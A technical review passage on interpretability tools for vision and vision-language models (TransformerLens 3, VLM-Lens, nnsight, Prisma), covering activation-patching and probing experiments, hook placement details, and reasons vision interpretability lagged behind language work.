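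The last experiment patched activations between a picture of two children and one of seven. A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means the model fully switched to the answer for two. Replacing all the image tokens switched the answer almost completely in early layers but lost its effect from about layer 15. Replacing the text tokens showed the opposite pattern, and the two curves crossed between layers 15 and 25.

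Much of this pattern is unavoidable, because all the information about the image is in the image tokens before the first layer, and the answer depends only on the final text token after the last layer. The location of the crossover is more informative, but it comes from one pair of images, so the layer numbers are tentative. The general pattern is plausible, since earlier research on other VLMs also found that image information moves into the text tokens partway through the model.

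Replacing only the last 16 or 32 image tokens had almost no effect in any layer. These tokens seemed likely places to store the count because they can attend to nearly the whole image, but the result rules them out as the main location. The paper concludes that the count is spread broadly over the image tokens, though it could still be concentrated in a small group elsewhere, perhaps the tokens that show the children.

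### VLM-Lens

VLM-Lens covers far more models but only records activations. *From Behavioral Performance to Internal Competence* (Sheta, Huang and colleagues, 2025) lists 16 base models with more than 30 variants, including LLaVA, Qwen2-VL, InternVL, Molmo, Pixtral and BLIP-2. The user specifies the model, image folder, prompt and modules to record in a short YAML file. One command then runs the model and saves the modules' outputs in an SQLite database, where each row also holds the image path, prompt and layer.

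Many VLMs need conflicting versions of the same Python packages, so VLM-Lens provides a separate installation for each. This saves anyone comparing several models from setting up these installations themselves.

VLM-Lens can record from modules anywhere in the network, not just the residual stream as Spectra's paper describes. Its example configuration for BLIP-2 records both the vision encoder's final layer norm and the language model's output scores. The paper correctly describes VLM-Lens as having no interventions, because its hooks save tensors and never replace them.

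Sheta and colleagues used the toolkit to test what eight models represent about simple scenes. The images and questions came from CLEVR, a dataset of computer-generated scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders. The questions asked about colour, material, number, shape and size, or had yes-or-no answers. For the middle and last layer of each model, they averaged the activations over all input tokens and trained a probe, a small network with 512 hidden units, to predict the answer. They trained a second probe on shuffled answers as a control.

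Probes on Qwen2-VL 7B and MiniCPM-o were almost perfect for many kinds of question. The probe on LLaVA 1.5 7B was only slightly better than its control. Colour was the easiest property to read from the models overall. Material, number and shape were harder, and the stronger models represented them best in the last layer.

The shuffled control shows that a probe isn't just memorizing, but the probe could still rely on the wording of the question, because the average includes the text tokens. Running the same questions with blank images would measure this. A successful probe also doesn't show that the model uses the information. Testing that requires an intervention, which a researcher would have to run in another library.

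A second experiment adapted the Stroop test from psychology, with images such as the word "white" in yellow letters on a blue background. The researchers compared the model's activations for these images with those for photographs of each colour, to see whether they corresponded to the word, the letter colour or the background colour.

### How far TransformerLens 3 goes

TransformerLens now covers all four of Spectra's model families and several others. Its *Releases* lists LLaVA support as early as version 2.13, and version 3.0 also has it. Over the summer, the developers added Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3-VL and SmolVLM's model family. Neo and colleagues say that TransformerLens supports only text models, which was true of the original library they cite but no longer true when their paper appeared in July 2026.

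The library's adapters differ in how much of the vision encoder they expose. Some put hooks on every block. Others treat the encoder as a single component, so a researcher can read only its input and output. The table combines information from the library's documentation and from the commit notes on GitCode.

| Model family | Vision encoder | Projector |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5, LLaVA-NeXT, LLaVA-OneVision | hooks on every block | hooks on input and output |
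| Gemma 3 | hooks on every block | hooks on input and output |
| Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3.5 | hooks on every block | hooks on input and output |
| Qwen3-VL | hooks on every block | hooks on input and output, and on the DeepStack mergers |
| SmolVLM, Idefics3 | apparently hooks inside | separate component |
| Mistral 3 | opaque | hooks on input and output |
| GLM-4V | opaque | separate component |
| Florence-2, Llama 4 | opaque | opaque |
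| Gemma 3n | no hooks | no hooks |

The encoders are opaque partly because their architectures are unusual. Mistral 3's encoder, Pixtral, uses two-dimensional rotary positions and restricts attention to blocks of tokens, and TransformerLens had no wrapper for this design. The library's *transformer_lens.model_bridge.supported_architectures.gemma3n module* describes the image and audio parts of Gemma 3n as left for a follow-up.

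The bridge uses Hugging Face's code for most of the vision computation, so wrong image features are less likely than wrong indices, which can arise in several ways.

In LLaVA, `hook_vision_out` is on the output of the whole CLIP encoder. The projector receives the patch tokens from one block earlier, so replacing the tensor at `hook_vision_out` should leave the model's answer unchanged. `hook_vision_proj_in`, on the projector's input, is the better choice for reading or changing what the language model will receive.

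Qwen's encoders have no class token and no separate batch dimension. They join the patches of all images into one long sequence, so `x[:, 0]`, which would select the first token in most ViTs, selects the first of each token's numbers instead. The patches are also out of row order, because the processor keeps each 2×2 block together for the merger. In Qwen3-VL, with an encoder grid $W$ patches wide, the patch at row $r$ and column $c$ of a single image is at

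$$i = 4\left(\left\lfloor \tfrac{r}{2} \right\rfloor \tfrac{W}{2} + \left\lfloor \tfrac{c}{2} \right\rfloor\right) + 2\,(r \bmod 2) + (c \bmod 2).$$

Qwen2.5-VL reorders the patches once more inside the encoder, to group them into attention windows, so this formula doesn't hold for its blocks.

TransformerLens' image tests are fairly basic. *transformer_lens.benchmarks.multimodal module* describes checks that the output has the right shape and contains no invalid numbers, that the model generates text, and that the cache fills up. A model that ignored its image could pass all of these. For the Qwen models, the developers also compared outputs on images with those of a fresh Hugging Face copy, and they matched exactly, including for the real Qwen2.5-VL 3B and Qwen3-VL 2B. The developers have tested Llama 4 only with a tiny random model, and they skipped the image tests because that model had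 no image processor.

Running models on images has exposed bugs that did not appear in text runs. Models in the SmolVLM family crashed on images because of how the bridge's layer norm laid out its output in memory. Qwen2.5-VL has no start-of-text token, so the bridge put an end-of-turn token before the prompt instead, and the 3B model generated nothing. The developers fixed both bugs.

Spectra is still easier for some experiments because it converts bounding boxes and locates the image in the sequence, which TransformerLens leaves to the user. It also supports attention blocking on Qwen models. TransformerLens leaves these models' text attention to Hugging Face's code because their rotary positions encode height, width and time separately, which makes the attention weights harder to replace.

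### nnsight

nnsight's wrapper for VLMs passes the prompt and the images through the model's own Hugging Face processor before the trace starts. As with any other model in nnsight, the researcher can then read or change every module, so no part of the encoder is opaque.

The wrapper doesn't help with image positions as Spectra does, so a researcher has to search for the image token's ID, find out whether the projector merges patches and account for the crop. Neo and colleagues report that users have had significant difficulty with nnsight on multimodal models, and link to one GitHub issue as an example. One issue is thin evidence of a general problem, but the difficulty is easy to believe because so many details vary between models. The problem is more inconvenience than missing features, since nnsight can perform every intervention in the counting study.

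### What remains hard to reach inside the image encoder

All of Spectra's hooks are in the language model, so an experiment with Spectra begins after the projector. The counting study therefore can't show whether Qwen3-VL's encoder has already counted the objects or whether the language model counts them from separate pieces of information. Neo and colleagues cite other research showing that the language model's output layer can turn hidden states from the middle of the encoder into sensible words, which suggests that the encoder is worth studying. They plan to add a second set of hooks for the encoder, with names that start with `vision.`.

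TransformerLens exposes more of the internals of CLIP and SigLIP encoders, but its component list names only the residual stream before and after each block and the inputs and outputs of attention and the MLP. It has no standard names for attention weights or individual heads, which much of the work with Prisma relies on. For an opaque encoder, a researcher can still attach ordinary PyTorch hooks to the Hugging Face modules inside the wrapper, or switch to nnsight.

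Researchers can also use Prisma to study LLaVA 1.5's image encoder, which is the same network as the standalone 336-pixel CLIP model because LLaVA's developers kept CLIP's weights fixed during training. If Prisma's copy of that checkpoint passes the usual comparison, a researcher can edit a single head in it, take the 576 patch tokens from `blocks.22.hook_resid_post`, and insert them at `hook_vision_proj_in` in TransformerLens to see how LLaVA's written answer changes. This doesn't work for models such as Qwen2.5-VL, whose encoder was trained together with the language model and has no standalone counterpart in Prisma.

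## Why vision tools came later than language tools

The Prisma paper argues that mechanistic interpretability of vision models fell behind work on language models partly because researchers lacked accessible tools, pretrained weights and standard code. If so, language researchers should have had these resources earlier, and the dates clearly support this. Vision research should also have sped up once the resources arrived, but that is harder to test because a field with few researchers also produces few tools, so the shortage could be a result of the lag as well as a cause.

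### What each field had, and when

| Resource | Language models | Vision transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Models with named hooks | TransformerLens, 2022; about 200 models in version 2 | HookedViT, 2024; more than 75 models by April 2025 |
| Largest dictionary collection of its time | Gemma Scope, 2024; more than 400 | Prisma, 2025; more than 80, plus transcoders |
| Feature browser | Neuronpedia, 2023; many models | demos for individual projects |
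| Standard circuit task | indirect object identification, 2022 | none |
| Benchmark for dictionaries | SAEBench, 2025 | ViSAEBench, 2026 |
| Teaching | the ARENA course, with exercises and solutions | three Prisma notebooks, 2024 |

TransformerLens had about a two-year lead, but Prisma's coverage was not far behind by 2025. Bryce Meyer, who maintained TransformerLens at the time, gave the figure of 200 models in an update on the funding site Manifund.

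The gap in dictionaries is wider. Gemma Scope, from Google DeepMind, has more than 30 million features for the Gemma 2 language models. Prisma's 80 dictionaries, with 49,152 features each, have about 4 million. That is still a lot for two image encoders of under 100 million parameters each, and the dictionaries cover every layer of both. The main shortage is that few image models have dictionaries at all. The computation needed for training doesn't explain this, since one of Prisma's CLIP dictionaries took only five hours to train.

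Neuronpedia is a website with a page for each feature, showing the texts that activate it most. A researcher who finds that feature 1234 affects a language model's answer can look it up and send a colleague the link. With most vision dictionaries, the researcher has to run a large set of images through the model to find out what a feature responds to.

The lack of a standard circuit task is a more serious problem. In indirect object identification, GPT-2 completes "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Researchers have mapped the heads involved, so anyone with a new method for finding circuits can check whether it finds those heads. Nobody has mapped a circuit in a vision transformer well enough to serve the same purpose. Several groups have tested their edits on typographic attacks, which at least makes the defences comparable, but a successful defence doesn't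 show that the method found the right components.

Beginners also get much more help with language tools. The June 2026 README of TransformerLens links to a course, videos on writing GPT-2 from scratch, a glossary, a reading list and a list of 200 open problems. Prisma launched with notebooks, toy models and its own open problems. These are enough to start a project, but they include few worked solutions.

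### How quickly techniques crossed over

Sparse autoencoders spread quickly from language models to vision models. *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* cites sparse autoencoder work on language models from 2023 and on CLIP from 2024. It concludes that methods from language research generally carry over with moderate changes. Some of the sparse autoencoder code carried over too, as with saev.

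Cross-layer transcoders took about a year to move from language models to vision transformers. In these networks, a feature that reads from one layer can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Anthropic used them to trace circuits in language models in 2025. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* applied them to CLIP ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16 in 2026. CLIP kept its classification accuracy with the transcoders in place, and in some cases improved on it.

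Automated circuit search was slower. A well-known method for language models dates from 2023, and Vi-CD, the connection-by-connection search built on Prisma, from 2026.

A shortage of tools would produce roughly this pattern. Training a dictionary requires only a set of vectors, which one ordinary PyTorch hook can supply. But circuit search requires intervening on thousands of separate connections, and writing the code for that from scratch for a ViT is a lot of work.

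However, circuit search also needs pairs of inputs that differ only in the detail under study, and these are much easier to make from text. A researcher can replace one name in a sentence with another that has the same number of tokens. Żukowska and colleagues needed an inpainting model to remove a zebra from a photograph, and any trace the model leaves in the background becomes part of the comparison. So circuit search might have come late to vision even with perfect libraries.

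### Vision had its own tools first

Vision was ahead before transformers. Much of mechanistic interpretability began with convolutional networks, which slide small learned filters over an image. Network Dissection (2017) tested whether individual neurons matched concepts that people had labelled in images. If $M$ is the region where a neuron is strongly active and $L$ the region labelled "dog", the score is the overlap between them:

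$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|M \cap L|}{|M \cup L|}.$$

In 2018, Google researchers released Lucid, a library that starts with random noise and adjusts the pixels until a chosen neuron responds strongly. The resulting picture gives an idea of what the neuron detects. OpenAI Microscope (2020) was a website with such pictures for the neurons of eight image networks, so vision had a public feature browser three years before Neuronpedia. Facebook's Captum (2019) calculates how much each pixel or internal unit contributed to a PyTorch model's output. Researchers also traced circuits by hand in the image network InceptionV1, for example to see how it builds curve detectors from simpler line detectors.

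The lag therefore concerns circuit-style work on transformers, for which the older tools were only partly suited. Researchers can read the connection between two channels of a convolutional network directly from its fixed weights, but a ViT's attention weights differ for every image, so researchers have to record them while the model runs and change them to see their effect. Lucid was also written for TensorFlow 1, while most ViT research uses PyTorch. Captum works on ViTs but has no common set of names for their heads and layers.

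Another reason is that some of the people who had built these tools switched to studying language models. Chris Olah, a central figure in the work on Lucid and InceptionV1, co-founded Anthropic, where the interpretability team focused on language models. Olah and Nelson Elhage built Garcon there, and TransformerLens credits Garcon's interface with inspiring its core features. Prisma then adapted those features for vision models.

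### nnsight was available and vision still lagged

Vision work was still well behind language work in 2025, even though nnsight already gave researchers access to the activations of any PyTorch model. The nnsight repository dates from 20 October 2023 and had 388 stars a year later, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. The lag suggests that researchers needed more than access to activations.

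This is evidence against the narrowest version of the claim, but nnsight had been public for only about five months when Joseph announced the rebuilt Prisma in 2024. PyTorch's own hooks are a better test because they had existed for years. Determined researchers did use similar methods on image models. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, for example, added their own system of hooks to a copy of OpenCLIP to study its attention heads. Researchers could already access the internals of these models, but each group had to build its own tools to do so.

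nnsight didn't remove that duplication for vision. All the examples in its README from that period use GPT-2. A vision researcher could wrap a ViT in one line but then had to work out the module names, the token layout and a replacement for the vocabulary. Prisma's developers also mention pretrained weights and standard code, and nnsight provides neither for image models. The broader claim, that vision lacked a complete and reusable set of materials, is consistent with what happened after nnsight's release.

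### Is vision harder to put into words?

A logit lens can turn almost any activation in a language model into words, but this works only partly or not at all in image models. *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* lists interpreting visual embeddings in human terms as a new problem that needs dedicated methods.

The lack of a vocabulary in vision models makes individual experiments harder, but it only weakly explains the overall lag. Convolutional networks have no vocabulary either, and vision researchers made rapid progress on them by looking at images. The same approach works for ViTs, where people found dictionary features clearly easier to interpret than neurons.

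One reader of Joseph's announcement argued that the lack of words could be an advantage. Language comes divided into familiar concepts, so researchers may try to force a language model's computation into those concepts and dismiss whatever doesn't fit as strange or unsystematic. With images, they know that they lack names for much of what they see. The reader expected language models to have many useful but nameless features too, and thought vision would be a good place to learn how to handle them. Joseph agreed, comparing language to one way of dividing up perception, and suggested that image models might be the more general case.

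Both arguments are speculative, and neither produces a measurable prediction. They do show why the shortage of words doesn't automatically favour studying language first.

### More variety among image encoders

Differences between encoders probably slowed the development of vision tools. CLIP, DINO and SigLIP differ in training, special tokens and how they compute their output, so a shared library has to handle many exceptions. Findings may also transfer poorly between encoders, since most of the dictionary scores that Gohil and colleagues compared depended mainly on the image model.

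Language models vary a lot too, but researchers made progress by concentrating on a few. Much of the early circuit work used GPT-2 Small or networks with only a few layers. Vision researchers could have settled on CLIP ViT-B/32 in the same way, since OpenAI released its weights in 2021. Someone would still have had to write and maintain standard code for it, so this explanation overlaps with the one from Prisma's developers.

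### Researchers chose to study language first

In the announcement, Joseph wrote that work on other kinds of data was "crucial" for safety because future AI systems would be multimodal. A critic replied in the comments that mechanistic interpretability had not yet done anything useful in any domain. The critic compared Joseph's argument to saying that fusion research must spread to many countries because the world will eventually need fusion plants everywhere, when somebody first has to build one that works. The critic thought methods for language would probably work on images too, and so saw vision research as reasonable diversification but not as crucial.

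The replies challenged different parts of this argument:

- A supporter of the project said that the aim was to understand models, not to beat other methods, and gave in-context learning as a success. The critic doubted that interpretability had explained it, and another commenter agreed that much about it remained confusing.
- The same supporter pointed out that image models attend in both directions and process patches differently from words. If such differences cause new problems, it is better to find them early.
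- The reader who discussed nameless features argued that image models offer more impressive behaviour for their size. Stable Diffusion produces detailed pictures with far fewer parameters than a comparably impressive language model, and its autoencoder is smaller still. It is also easier to construct realistic image inputs for which the ideal output is known, whereas nobody knows the ideal scores for the next word in a sentence.

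The point about size is the most practical reply, but as the reader said, it applies mainly to models that generate or reconstruct images. Prisma supported classifiers and CLIP at the time. CLIP ViT-B/32's image encoder takes little compute to study, but so does GPT-2 Small, which isn't much larger.

Joseph accepted much of the criticism and said it might change how the project was presented. The critic had also asked for methods that solve a concrete problem better than existing ones. A year later, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues came closer to this with their defence against typographic attacks, the best published at the time.

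The critic's priorities, right or wrong, seem to have been common, and the field was small enough for this to matter. Anthropic (2024) estimated that there were perhaps 50 full-time positions in mechanistic interpretability worldwide, 17 of them on its own team, so about a third of the field worked for one company, whose main product is a language model. The TransformerLens README also gives "there aren't enough people" as the reason some research has not been done.

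This is the strongest alternative to the infrastructure explanation because it accounts for both the missing papers and the missing tools. The two causes also reinforce each other. If only a handful of people work on vision, nobody has much reason to maintain a library for them, and without a library, a new student will probably choose language.

### Who uses Prisma?

Żukowska and colleagues' circuit study is the clearest example of Prisma's use outside its own team. The developers hoped the library would make this kind of work possible, and it would have taken far longer with separate code for each model.

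Other groups still write their own software. Beattie, Stevens and colleagues trained their dictionaries with saev, which Stevens develops. The residual replacement model and the benchmark by Gohil and colleagues each came with a separate codebase. Researchers who study dictionaries have less reason to adopt Prisma because they mostly need to record activations from one layer, and because some of the models they care about are newer than Prisma's released dictionaries.

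More than 500 public repositories depended on TransformerLens by 2025, according to Sheikh Abdur Raheem Ali, who endorsed the project on Manifund. They included repositories from Meta, Redwood Research and Apollo Research. The figure probably includes course exercises and abandoned projects, so it isn't a count of papers, but far fewer repositories depend on Prisma.

Vision interpretability grew after Prisma's release, but this is weak evidence for the developers' claim, because sparse autoencoders became popular at the same time and much of the new work used other code. A stronger test would be whether people who adopted Prisma started projects they had previously given up on, but nobody seems to have collected this information.

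### Who keeps the libraries working

Even the most popular library, TransformerLens, has depended on very little money and one main person at a time. Nanda created it, Meyer later maintained it, and Larson took over in February 2026 when Meyer had to step back. In 2025, the project applied on Manifund for \$10,000 for two months of Meyer's work and \$3,000 for another contributor. It estimated that \$30,000 would cover Meyer's work for the rest of the year. Nanda funded the first two months, and full-time development later had funding until the end of 2025.

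Prisma had less support of this kind. It grew out of Blake Richards's laboratory at Mila, a research institute in Montreal, with help from grants, fellowships and volunteers. The grants and fellowships mainly fund research, and a graduate student gets little credit for fixing a converter when a model's code changes. Some parts of Prisma, such as its dictionary trainer, are dated.

Changes in TransformerLens could also create work for vision researchers. Prisma uses the old hook names, such as `hook_resid_pre`, which TransformerLens 3 supports only through its alias layer. Larson expects the aliases to last throughout version 3 but lists their removal as a possible change for version 4. If they are removed, code written for Prisma would no longer use the same hook names as current code for language models.

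Software can also become unusable when its dependencies change. Lucid still contains good ideas, but running it requires a version of TensorFlow that Google no longer supports. A library for ViTs faces a milder form of this problem whenever timm or Hugging Face reorganizes its models.

### More than fifty adapters in one change

In April 2026, Larson was working on a tool that would use Anthropic's Claude to draft an adapter from a model's Hugging Face architecture name. That summer, one change to TransformerLens, titled "Architecture Gaps Fable Sweep", added more than 50 adapters. The commit notes list Claude Fable 5 as co-author throughout. In its first two years, the library had gained support for only about half that many model families.

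Many of the new adapters are short because the models they support closely resemble older ones. The adapter for Jais 2, an Arabic and English model, reuses the one for Nvidia's Nemotron. Others duplicated each other's code, and the developers later merged the shared parts of six, reducing them from 948 lines to 282.

New architectures also keep appearing. When the developers searched Hugging Face again in July, they removed 49 architectures from their list of unsupported ones but added 19 new ones, so the total fell only from 514 to 484.

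Checking models is now the slower part. The July registry listed 15,585 supported models, of which 1,109 (about 7%) had been through verification. Models with more than roughly 10 billion parameters were too large for the developers' test setup, so for some families they could check only a tiny version with random weights.

The adapter for Arcee's Trinity models had a bug, but a tiny version of the model passed every test. When the developers ran a real model with 6 billion parameters, its loss in compatibility mode was 10.87 instead of 2.34, because layer norm folding had changed what the model computed. The error probably didn't show up in the tiny model because new layer norms usually start with a scale of 1, and folding in a scale of 1 changes nothing.

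Adapters also need maintenance. The published code for the text model Dream stopped working with version 5 of Hugging Face's library, so Dream's adapter includes two patches. An AI model can write such patches too, but someone still has to notice the failure.

Ten of the new adapters are for models that take images along with text, and none is for an image encoder on its own. The change covered GPT-1, from 2018, and HyenaDNA, a model of DNA sequences, but CLIP and DINO were still missing. The developers' work on verifying plain ViTs appears in a later change. By then, writing an adapter took so little work that the effort hardly explains why vision models came later. The order seems to reflect the priorities of a project that its developers still describe as a library for language models. The public compatibility table, TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Models*, has a column for the quality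 of a model's English text but none for its performance on images.

The same approach could help Prisma. Its output comparison gives a coding agent a clear target and lets it correct most mistakes without help. A person would still need to choose models worth converting and check intermediate activations, which the comparison doesn't cover.
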